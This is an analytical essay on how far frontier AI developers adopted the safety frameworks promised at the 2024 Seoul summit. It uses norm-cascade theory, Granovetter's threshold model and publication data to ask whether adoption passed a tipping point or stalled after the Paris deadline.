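# Tipping points and holdouts in the adoption of frontier AI safety frameworks

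## What developers promised in Seoul and why its spread matters

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out how it will assess severe risks from those models, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it will do as a model nears that level. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish one before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies made the same promise just before the Paris summit. The promise was voluntary, so its value depends heavily on how many developers keep it, which ones, and whether the rest follow their example.

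### Frontier models and safety frameworks

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. General-purpose models write, program and answer questions across many fields, unlike a system that only reads X-rays. A frontier developer is a company or institute that builds such models at or near the highest capability of the day. Because "frontier" is a relative term, membership of this group can change within months as firms fall behind or new ones catch up.

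The idea of a safety framework came from 2023 work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic called its document a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework. The documents are much alike despite their different titles. Buhl and two co-authors (2025) divide such frameworks into three core areas: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions inside the company and who checks them.

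Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability that would make severe harm markedly more likely if a model had it, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon. The developer tests its models for that ability and, if it finds it, applies safeguards it described in advance. This method is attractive because a company can test for a capability before release, rather than waiting to observe the harm.

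OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. One way a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

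OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It tightened security and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, had delayed parts of its development and release, and considered the safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later. The threshold, written in advance, therefore changed what OpenAI did. But OpenAI wrote the threshold itself and decided both when Astra had crossed it and when the safeguards were sufficient. The Seoul commitments leave the same decisions to each signatory.

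### What the Seoul commitments contain

The two host governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series that had begun at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. The commitments apply only to companies and are separate from the Seoul Declaration, which governments signed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. In effect, the governments asked the rest of the industry to adopt a practice that these three leading companies had started.

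The signatories' central promise, made in the opening paragraph, is to develop and deploy frontier models responsibly and to demonstrate how they have done so by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. The text then lists three outcomes, divided into eight numbered commitments.

| Outcome | No. | What the company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, assess and manage risks | I | Assess risks across the model's life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
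| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and monitor how close a model is to them |
| | III | Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to carry out I to IV |
| 2. Be accountable | VI | Adhere to I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources |
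| 3. Be transparent | VII | Tell the public how it is implementing I to VI, within limits |
| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it |

Commitment II calls for the most detail. A company should explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk, and take input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate. It may base the thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the thresholds.

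Commitment IV contains the strongest pledge, in which companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds. Under commitment II, each company sets its own thresholds, so the pledge will rarely restrain a company that sets them very high and cannot be applied to one that sets none.

Other clauses give the signatories considerable discretion. They may change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but they should still share it with trusted actors such as their home governments. Because commitment VIII includes the words "if at all", a company could satisfy it by reporting that no outsider takes part. The signatories also affirm a list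 of current best practices, including red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses), protecting unreleased models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

The commitments set no penalty for a company that misses the deadline, publishes something empty or later drops its framework. They also name no body to judge whether a framework is adequate.

The people who welcomed the commitments knew this. Some looked to law to make up for it, and others looked more to reputation and example. Their statements appear in the UK government's press release announcing the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, wrote that the voluntary pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory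 measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, saw the pledge as a foundation for domestic regulation. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, expected the commitments to become established as best practice across the global industry. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thought they would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

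### Who signed

The sixteen original signatories came from six countries:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- China: Zhipu AI

The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an update that added further organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the same day that they were NVIDIA and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. These additions brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

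The British government described the original sixteen as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". The list only partly matches the group of frontier developers. NVIDIA is principally a chipmaker, and Samsung is best known for phones and memory. The twenty do not include DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model had caused a sharp fall in NVIDIA's share price only weeks before NVIDIA signed. Counting the signatories who kept their word is therefore different from counting the frontier developers with a safety framework, and the second count bears more directly on risk.

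### From a promise to a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms, defined as standards of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, develop in three stages. In the first, emergence, committed advocates persuade a few states to adopt a norm. If enough states do, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which others follow quickly because they feel pressure to conform and want standing among their peers. In the third stage, internalization, the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone debates it. Votes for women followed this course. Before 1930, countries granted them only under strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations, but after 1930 countries did so even without that pressure. Norms do not always progress from one stage to the next, and many never reach a tipping point.

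The candidate norm is that a responsible frontier developer publishes a safety framework. METR and the two host governments did the persuading, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind led by example. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, welcomed the commitments in Seoul as a step towards wider use of practices like OpenAI's own framework. The commitments also put the norm in writing, which Finnemore and Sikkink think strongly helps a cascade because it makes clear what the norm is and what counts as breaking it.

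Because the commitments carry no sanction, it matters whether adoption has passed the tipping point, after which other developers follow without the pressure that won over the first ones. If it has, a developer without a framework should find that its peers, customers and staff expect one, and the gaps in adoption should close over time. If it has not, the holdouts have little reason to move until a law makes them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, said the commitments were meant to get companies to identify red lines and plan what they would do on crossing them, and called industry buy-in critical to governing frontier AI. It also matters which developers adopt, not only how many. Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm usually needs at least about a third of all states to adopt it before it tips, but add that some states are critical to its success and others are not.

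Finnemore and Sikkink's theory is about states. Companies differ from states in ways that could matter, since they compete for customers and a legislature can compel them. But Finnemore and Sikkink took the term for the theory's central idea, "norm cascade", from Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who studied social norms within a country, and they noted that norms seem to work in similar ways within countries and between them. That is some reason to try the theory on about twenty firms, while keeping the differences in mind.

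### Three meanings of adoption

Adopting the norm can mean signing the commitments, publishing a framework, or publishing one with real content. The answer to the question above may depend on which meaning is used.

Signing the Seoul commitments is the easiest form of adoption. Twenty companies have signed, when governments were asking them to and they had or could soon expect publicity. A signature is evidence that a company wanted to be seen to agree with the norm, which has some value in a theory based on reputation, but it does not change how the company builds or releases a model.

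Publishing a framework takes more than promising one, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, all of them signatories, which left eight of the twenty without one. A month earlier, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) had noted that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. Even this count involves some judgement. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither company, but a looser standard could have brought the total to fourteen.

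The content of the frameworks is the hardest to establish, and it is what the commitments were meant to secure. METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that all of them described safeguards for deployed models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development. The Seoul text allows other kinds of thresholds, so the absence of a capability threshold is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored frameworks, also twelve in number, against 65 weighted criteria and gave them low scores. The commitments were often so vague that a reader could not predict what a company would decide, or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such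 a young field, since they took their criteria from industries with decades of practice in managing risk.

Developers can also change their frameworks after publishing them, as the Seoul text permits. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. A framework that satisfied the commitments when it was published may no longer do so two years later, and a thin one may have improved.

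## How the tipping-point test works

Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third rule and the idea of critical states as tentative hypotheses about critical mass, the adopters needed to tip a norm. One-third is a minimum, so a norm that fewer than a third of states have adopted has probably not tipped, but one that has passed a third may still stall. They add that nobody can predict the exact number, because some states matter more than others. They support the figure with two cases, votes for women and the ban on land mines.

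### Votes for women

Finnemore and Sikkink date the start of the suffrage campaign to the Seneca Falls Convention, an American women's rights meeting of 1848. By 1930, twenty countries, about a third of those then in existence, had given women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so over the next twenty years. Counting from 1848, the pace rose from one country every four years to more than two a year. That exaggerates the change, because campaigners spent the first decades building a movement. Counting from 1890, the earlier pace was one country every two years, and the later pace was still about five times as fast.

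The dates come from Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, who studied 133 countries from 1890 to 1990 in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997). They found that over the twentieth century, national politics and organisations had less influence on whether a country gave women the vote, while links to other countries had more. This shift in causes is better evidence of a tipping point than the rise in pace, which could have had many explanations. When a country with no strong suffrage movement gives women the vote, influence from abroad is a likely reason.

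Part of the speed-up, though, may reflect the arrival of new states rather than pressure on old ones. If twenty states were a third of the total, there were about sixty states in 1930, and only forty had yet to act. Unless the two counts define a country differently, at least eight of the forty-eight later adopters became independent after 1930. A new state writing its first electoral law has no old rule to defend. This problem is worse for frontier AI, where the group of potential adopters is less stable.

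The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele offers a rival explanation. She argues that in the most common type of case, where women won the vote gradually, reform depended on electoral competition. Politicians who faced a serious contest supported reform if they believed women would, on average, vote for their party. Teele thinks activism was necessary too. But if electoral calculation drove many of the reforms, a run of adoptions can occur even though few adopters care what the others think. A company might likewise publish a safety framework because it helps to win contracts.

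New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted women's suffrage first, and the more powerful United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. Finnemore and Sikkink also discuss the idea that norms spread more easily from states that others regard as successful. Safety frameworks had this advantage from the start, because three of the strongest developers were the first to publish them.

### The land-mine treaty

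The land-mine case moved much faster and is better documented. By May 1997, according to Finnemore and Sikkink, 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, again about a third of the total. The Ottawa treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines, opened for signature that December. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, the official register of who joined and when, shows that 123 states signed that month and only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified. Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly write that 124 states ratified the treaty that month. A state that signs a treaty announces that it means to join, but it becomes a party only when it ratifies.

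Ratifications followed at a rising pace. *The Road to 40* (1998), a dated list from the Arms Control Association, an American group that follows weapons treaties, lists four in the first quarter of 1998, sixteen in the second and twenty-two in the third. Burkina Faso's ratification on 16 September was the fortieth, which triggered the treaty's entry into force on 1 March 1999. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that when a norm is set out in a treaty, the treaty's entry into force can serve as a proxy for the point of critical mass.

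This gives several possible dates for the same tipping point. Declared support for a ban reached 60 states in May 1997, and a burst of signatures followed. Ratifications did not reach 60 until Spain's in January 1999, and the pace then fell, from 55 ratifications in 1998 to 32 in 1999 on the United Nations register. So the land-mine norm spread faster after the one-third mark if declaring support counts as adoption, but more slowly if only ratification does. Anyone who applies the test to safety frameworks has to decide what counts as adoption before looking at the pace, because signing the Seoul commitments is closer to declaring support, and publishing a framework is closer to ratifying.

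A state is critical mainly if the norm's aim would be compromised without it. In the land-mine case, a state that neither made nor used mines would not have been critical, but France and Britain both produced them. Finnemore and Sikkink think the two countries' decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty could well have contributed to the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature. Their example is South Africa under Nelson Mandela, whose support influenced other states, especially in Africa.

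A norm can spread even if some critical states don't join. The United States first supported a ban on land mines and then refused to join the treaty, but the norm still spread. The Arms Control Association's *Fortieth Ratification Sets Clock for Ottawa Treaty's Entry Into Force* (1998) reported that China, Russia and the United States, all critical states by the main criterion, were still using land mines and that the treaty would take effect without them. A norm can therefore cascade among most states and still fall well short of its aim.

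A holdout's statements can show that a norm influences it. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt it had to explain why it needed mines in South Korea, and that without a norm it would have had nothing to explain. They treat such justifications as evidence that a norm exists, whether or not anyone obeys it. By this reasoning, a developer provides some evidence for the norm if it gives reasons for having no safety framework, but not if it never mentions the subject.

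Adoption can also reverse. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and says the five states gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason. All five had joined late, between 2003 and 2012, and all five border Russia. The border would explain both why they hesitated to give up mines and why they wanted them back, so their exits don't show that states that join late in order to conform are also the first to leave.

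The norm has not collapsed. UN News' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged the states that had left to rejoin quickly and praised Lebanon for deciding to join despite grave threats to its security. Still, the withdrawals are a warning for any norm of restraint among rivals. Russia never joined, and five states that had joined eventually judged that its conduct made the treaty too great a burden.

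### Why the theory cannot predict a tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink concede that although scholars had convincing quantitative evidence that norms tip, they had no theory of why it happens and no criteria for specifying beforehand where, when or how it will. In practice, researchers find a tipping point by looking back over a completed history. The one-third figure describes where the tipping point fell in cases that had one.

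To judge whether a norm that is still being adopted will keep spreading after it reaches a third of its population, one would need to know which norms got that far and then failed. Finnemore and Sikkink do not list any. They do mention one failure, the temperance campaign against alcohol, which many of the suffrage organisers also ran. It never reached a critical mass, and they do not say how many states it won. Without such counts, nobody can say whether a norm that reaches a third of its population usually goes on to spread or does so only half the time.

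### Granovetter's threshold model

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), a sociology paper published twenty years before Finnemore and Sikkink's, supplies part of the missing explanation. It models choices between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, where the costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each. Every person has a threshold, the share of the group that must act before they do. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls instigators, act even if nobody else does.

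His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The instigator breaks a window and nobody follows, because nobody is willing to be second. Raising one person's threshold by 1 reduces the riot from 100 people to one.

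The general version needs one equation. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group that has acted by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

If 60 percent have joined, for example, the total in the next round is the share of people with thresholds of 60 percent or less. Growth stops at the first level where *r* = *F*(*r*), because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. Above a tipping point, *F*(*r*) is larger than *r*, so each round brings in more people until the total reaches the next level where the two are equal.

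Small differences can also matter in less contrived crowds. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds were normally distributed around an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation, or spread. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just above that value, it jumped to nearly 100. Granovetter could explain the jump mathematically but saw no obvious sociological reason for it.

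The same exercise works for twenty firms deciding whether to publish a safety framework. The thresholds below are invented, and each is the number of other firms that must publish before a given firm will.

| Thresholds of the twenty firms | Firms that end up publishing |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19 | 20 |
| The same, but the firm at 1 moves to 2 | 1 |
| Three leaders at 0, the rest at 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 19 | 20 |
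| The same, but the firm at 7 moves to 8 | 7 |

The last row shows how a single outside intervention can restart a stalled cascade. Three leaders publish unprompted, four more firms follow, and adoption stops at seven firms, which is 35 percent of the group and just over the one-third mark. Two of the thirteen holdouts would publish if just one more firm did. If a government persuades or compels either of them to publish, the other follows, and then all the rest do without further intervention.

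Granovetter warned against inferring people's dispositions from the final count. In the example, adoption could stall at seven companies without the other thirteen objecting to safety frameworks, or reach all twenty without every company believing in them. He was partly criticising sociologists who explained group behaviour by norms that the members had come to share.

The model can also give some actors more influence than others. In Granovetter's example, a person counts friends double. Similarly, an AI firm might publish its safety framework once half of a group of twenty firms has done so. If eight have published, that is only 40 percent. But if six of those eight are the firm's closest rivals and it counts each of them twice, it perceives 14 adopters against 12 non-adopters, or 54 percent, and it publishes. This is one way to understand critical states, since adoption by an actor that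 many others watch closely influences them more than a raw count would suggest.

Chance also affects whether a behavior spreads. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 formed at random in a city whose residents' thresholds ran evenly from 0 to 99 percent, 51 percent of them would produce no rioters or just one, because they lacked either an instigator or anyone willing to be second. For groups of twenty, with thresholds running evenly from 0 to 95 percent in steps of five, the figure is about 49 percent. There is only one frontier AI industry, so no one can repeat the process to find out whether a stall was due to chance.

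Two of the model's assumptions fit competing firms badly. In the simple version, people who join never leave, whereas developers can withdraw or weaken a framework. The other assumption is that each person becomes more willing to join as more people join. A company may become less willing, because the more its rivals slow down to test their models, the more customers it can win by not slowing down.

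### An experiment with a committed minority

Granovetter made up his thresholds. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) set out to produce real tipping points under controlled conditions. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for the same pictured face. Players earned ten cents for each match and lost ten for each mismatch, according to *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). They saw only their own partner's answer and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

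Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and stuck to it whatever their partners did. In five of the groups, the confederates made up less than 25 percent, and the new name failed. By the final round, only 6 percent of the ordinary players on average were using it. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and most of the ordinary players in each group switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, and in one pair of groups a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

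Centola and colleagues do not expect the tipping point to be 25 percent (five members in a group of twenty) in every setting. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 percent, and in their simulations the tipping point depends on how many past encounters people take into account. It was about 24 percent with a memory of twelve encounters, which fitted the players well, and about 40 percent with a memory of a hundred.

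The larger difficulty is that the experiment was about coordination. Players wanted only to match and had no reason to prefer either name, so once enough partners were typing "Mary", a player who typed it too earned more and gave up nothing. A developer with a safety framework still bears costs when every rival has one, including staff, testing and perhaps a delayed release. A developer may also profit from being the only one without a framework, whereas no player in the naming game could gain by typing a different name from everyone else.

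Centola and colleagues simulated groups in which players earned more for matching on one name than on the other. A committed minority could overturn the established name even when it earned players twice as much as the new one. When the new name earned twice as much, a minority of less than 10 percent was enough. But even in these simulations, players earned money only by matching. The results therefore bear mainly on the parts of the practice that resemble a convention, such as what to call the document or whether to organise it around capability thresholds. They are weak evidence on whether a company will hold back a profitable model.

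The confederates were also more committed than companies usually are. They never gave in, however often this lost their partners money. A developer that reserves the right to relax its safeguards if its rivals do not apply similar ones would not count as part of a committed minority in this sense, because its behaviour depends on theirs.

### From states to competing firms

The original theory explains cascades by the motives of states and their leaders. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that at the tipping point, enough states, including enough critical ones, have endorsed a norm to change what people expect of a state, or of a smaller group such as liberal states. Leaders then comply to belong to the group and to gain legitimacy at home, where citizens increasingly judge their government by comparing it with others.

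A company has customers, investors and staff instead of citizens. They can compare it with its rivals, so it may want to be identified as a "responsible frontier developer". The mechanism then works only on firms that want that identity. A developer that competes on price, or whose customers never ask about severe risks, may lose little by not adopting a framework. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states that feel insecure about their standing to embrace new norms most eagerly. If that carries over to companies, newer developers trying to win the trust of governments and large customers should be quicker to publish frameworks than established companies whose standing is secure.

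The test is weaker for firms than for states in other ways too. One firm out of twenty changes the share of adopters by five percentage points, compared with about half a point for one state out of about 180, so a merger or one chief executive's change of mind can move the group above or below the one-third mark. The firms' decisions are also far from independent, since sixteen of them made the same promise on the same day at the request of the same two governments.

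The cases also differ in competition and law. A country that gave women the vote did not risk losing business to a neighbour that refused. Joining the mine ban could put a country at a disadvantage against a rival that stayed out, and the five withdrawals show that this can lead countries to leave. Because a legislature can compel companies to adopt frameworks, universal adoption might simply mean that they are obeying the law.

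Part of the theory still applies to AI developers. There are few of them, they can easily read one another's documents, and the close resemblance between their frameworks suggests that they do. Peer influence should be at least as easy among twenty firms as among 180 states. But the theory is much less numerically precise when applied to firms, so one-third is at most a rough guide.

### Four checks

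Put together, the two hypotheses and the suffrage evidence give four things to check in the case of safety frameworks.

| Check | Question | Evidence in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Share | Have at least a third of the firms adopted? | Seven or more of a group of twenty |
| Critical adopters | Do the adopters include firms without which the aim is compromised? | Frameworks from the developers whose models could cause the most severe harm |
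| Pace | Do holdouts adopt faster after the one-third mark than before it? | A rising share of the remaining holdouts adopting in each period |
| Compulsion | Do later adopters act without outside compulsion? | Frameworks from firms that no law obliges to publish |

The share of adopters is the easiest to measure and the least informative. It depends on whether thin frameworks count and on who belongs in the group, which could be the twenty signatories or the developers at the frontier. A low share would be good evidence that the norm has not tipped, but a high share would not settle whether it has, because adoption can still stall, as it did at seven among the invented firms.

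When deciding which developers are critical adopters, we should consider whether the norm can achieve its aim without them before we consider their stature. A widely admired company can make a norm respectable and so lead others to adopt it, as South Africa did for the landmine ban. But if a developer that hasn't adopted the norm releases a model as dangerous as any adopter's, the harm that the frameworks are meant to prevent can still occur.

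In a small group, the share of remaining holdouts that adopt each year is a better measure of pace than the number that adopt, because fewer holdouts remain over time. If three of twenty holdouts publish frameworks in one year and three of the last eight do so in a later year, the count is the same, but the rate has risen from 15 to about 38 percent. Deadlines distort this rate, however. Of the 123 states that signed the Ottawa treaty in December 1997, 121 signed on the 3rd or 4th, during the two-day signing conference, so the dates are little evidence of how fast the norm was spreading. A cluster of safety frameworks just before the Paris summit would need the same caution, and what firms did in the months after the summit would be better evidence.

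Compulsion is the most important of the four, because a cascade, unlike a successful campaign, spreads without it. Not all pressure counts against a cascade. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a norm that has tipped spreads through praise, criticism and even some material incentives from peers. A law that requires publication is different, because a firm may obey it without caring what its peers think. The governments' request in Seoul falls somewhere between, since it came from outside the industry but carried no penalty. If a law takes effect while the practice is spreading, the best remaining evidence comes from firms the law doesn't cover and from those that published before a law was expected.

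## Who published, when, and what share that makes

Twelve of the twenty signatories (60 percent) had published a safety framework by March 2025, and METR listed the same twelve that December. That share is well above the one-third mark, but seven of the twelve appear to have published within a few weeks of the Paris deadline, and since then most of the activity has been earlier adopters revising their frameworks.

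### The twelve first publications

The table gives the date of each company's first framework and the running total as a share of the twenty companies. The share is slightly artificial before February 2025 because the twenty include four companies that had not yet signed.

| Company | First framework | Running total | Share of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 1 | 5% |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 2 | 10% |
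| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 3 | 15% |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 4 | 20% |
| Magic | By October 2024 | 5 | 25% |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 6 | 30% |
| G42 | Probably 3 to 8 February 2025 | 7 | 35% |
| Cohere | Probably 3 to 8 February 2025 | 8 | 40% |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 9 | 45% |
| Amazon, xAI (a draft) and NVIDIA | By March 2025, probably after Microsoft | 12 | 60% |

The three pioneers' publication dates come from the companies themselves. Anthropic (2023) and OpenAI (2023) dated their documents, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's framework four days before the Seoul summit.

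Naver (2024) announced its framework in a press release on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing the commitments, and the framework gives the same day as its initial publication date. An English version on Naver's blog is dated 7 August, while Lee (2026), a reporter for the Korean news outlet Edaily, places the launch at the Seoul summit in May. The company's own document is the best authority, and none of these dates changes the running total by much.

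Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published its policy no later than October 2024, when METR mentioned it in a footnote to its comparison of frameworks.

Meta issued its framework on 3 February 2025 and introduced it in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (Meta, 2025). Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which holds a copy of METR's index from March 2026, gives the same date for Meta and 8 February for Microsoft.

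The exact dates for the other five are less certain, but all five had published by March 2025, when METR included them in its comparison. METR's index seems to list companies in order of publication. The known dates fit that order, except that Magic comes before Naver, which would make sense if METR dated Naver's framework by its English version. If the order is chronological, G42 and Cohere published between Meta and Microsoft, and Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA published after Microsoft.

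Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the AI Seoul Summit, so Stelling and colleagues give the summit too much credit when they write that their twelve companies published "following" it. Magic published months before it signed any commitment, making it the clearest case in the group of a company adopting the practice without having promised to.

Thirteen of the original sixteen signatories had no framework when they signed. Seven of those thirteen, or 54 percent, had published one by March 2025, a month after the deadline: Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The 60 percent figure is higher partly because it includes the three companies that already had frameworks when they signed.

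### The day adoption passed one-third

Adoption among the twenty signatories passed one-third when the seventh company published. Based only on the dates known for certain, this happened no later than 8 February 2025, because Microsoft was at least the seventh to publish. If METR's order is chronological, G42 was the seventh, and this happened a few days earlier. Adoption therefore almost certainly passed one-third in the last week before the Paris deadline.

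At least three and perhaps five more companies published within weeks of the seventh. We would expect a rush like this from either a norm cascade or a deadline. Because the one-third mark and the deadline fell within a week of each other, we can't tell from the February 2025 rush which of them caused it.

### Deadline or imitation

Other evidence from that week suggests that companies at different stages of adoption were working to the Paris deadline. Meta said its framework was in line with the commitment it had made in Seoul. Google DeepMind, which already had a framework, released an updated one on 4 February, and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) linked the timing to the coming summit. On 7 February, OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) reported the company's progress on the promises it had made at Bletchley and Seoul.

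The spacing also makes direct imitation unlikely. In Granovetter's model, each company waits until it sees enough others act. Microsoft published five days after Meta. A large company can hardly draft a framework, get its lawyers and researchers to agree on it and win executive approval in that time, so Microsoft must have started well before Meta published. The same is true of G42 and Cohere if they published in the days between.

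The quiet period before February fits the same explanation. The deadline came 265 days after the Seoul announcement, and in the first 257 of those days, going by METR's order, only Naver and perhaps Magic published a first framework. If companies had mainly been copying one another, we'd expect the publications to be more spread out, because firms would have reached their thresholds at different times and taken different amounts of time to write.

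The earlier summit may have had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Google DeepMind published its first framework in the week before Seoul, and a commentator in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, hoped that the document was so short because the company had rushed to publish it in time. This is an outsider's guess, but a reasonable one. If it's right, summits influenced the timing of at least three first frameworks with firm dates.

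Companies may still have influenced each other. The three pioneers' frameworks had been public for more than eight months by February 2025, and later adopters could use them as models. A shared deadline can also create peer pressure. A company that expects most of its rivals to bring a framework to Paris may not want to arrive without one, and it can act on that expectation before any of them publishes. Publication dates cannot reveal this kind of influence because the companies all act at once.

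A deadline wasn't enough to produce a framework either, so the fixed date explains when companies published much better than it explains which ones did. Eight signatories had the same deadline and published nothing that METR would count. Two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed only three days before the deadline, which partly excuses missing the day itself, but NVIDIA signed at the same time and had published by March. The other six had almost nine months between signing and the deadline.

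### After the deadline

If adoption had become self-sustaining, the pressure on the holdouts should have been greatest from March 2025, when most of their fellow signatories had frameworks and the deadline had passed. The table shows the share of remaining holdouts that published in each period, assuming the five companies without an exact date published in February or March 2025.

| Period | Holdouts at the start | First frameworks | Share of holdouts |
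|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to the Seoul summit | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Seoul summit to January 2025 | 17 | 2 | 12% |
| February to March 2025 | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| March to December 2025 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The first, second and last periods each lasted about eight or nine months, so they are roughly comparable. The eight holdouts on METR's March 2025 index were the same eight on its December index. The only visible progress was in the documents. For example, xAI's was no longer a draft, and OpenAI's was no longer a beta.

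xAI could be counted as adopting the norm only when it finished its framework. In that case, six of fifteen holdouts published around the deadline, and one of the remaining nine did so later in 2025. That is 11 percent, about the same rate as in the months after Seoul. Adoption would then have continued slowly after the deadline instead of stopping, but it would not have accelerated.

Eight holdouts are also too few to support a precise conclusion. If each had the same 12 percent chance of publishing between March and December 2025 as the average holdout had in the months after Seoul, and they decided independently, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of them published. At twice that rate, the chance would be 12 percent. But if the holdouts had kept publishing at the rate of February and March, it would be less than 1 percent. The absence of new frameworks is therefore strong evidence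 against a fast cascade, but only weak evidence against slow growth.

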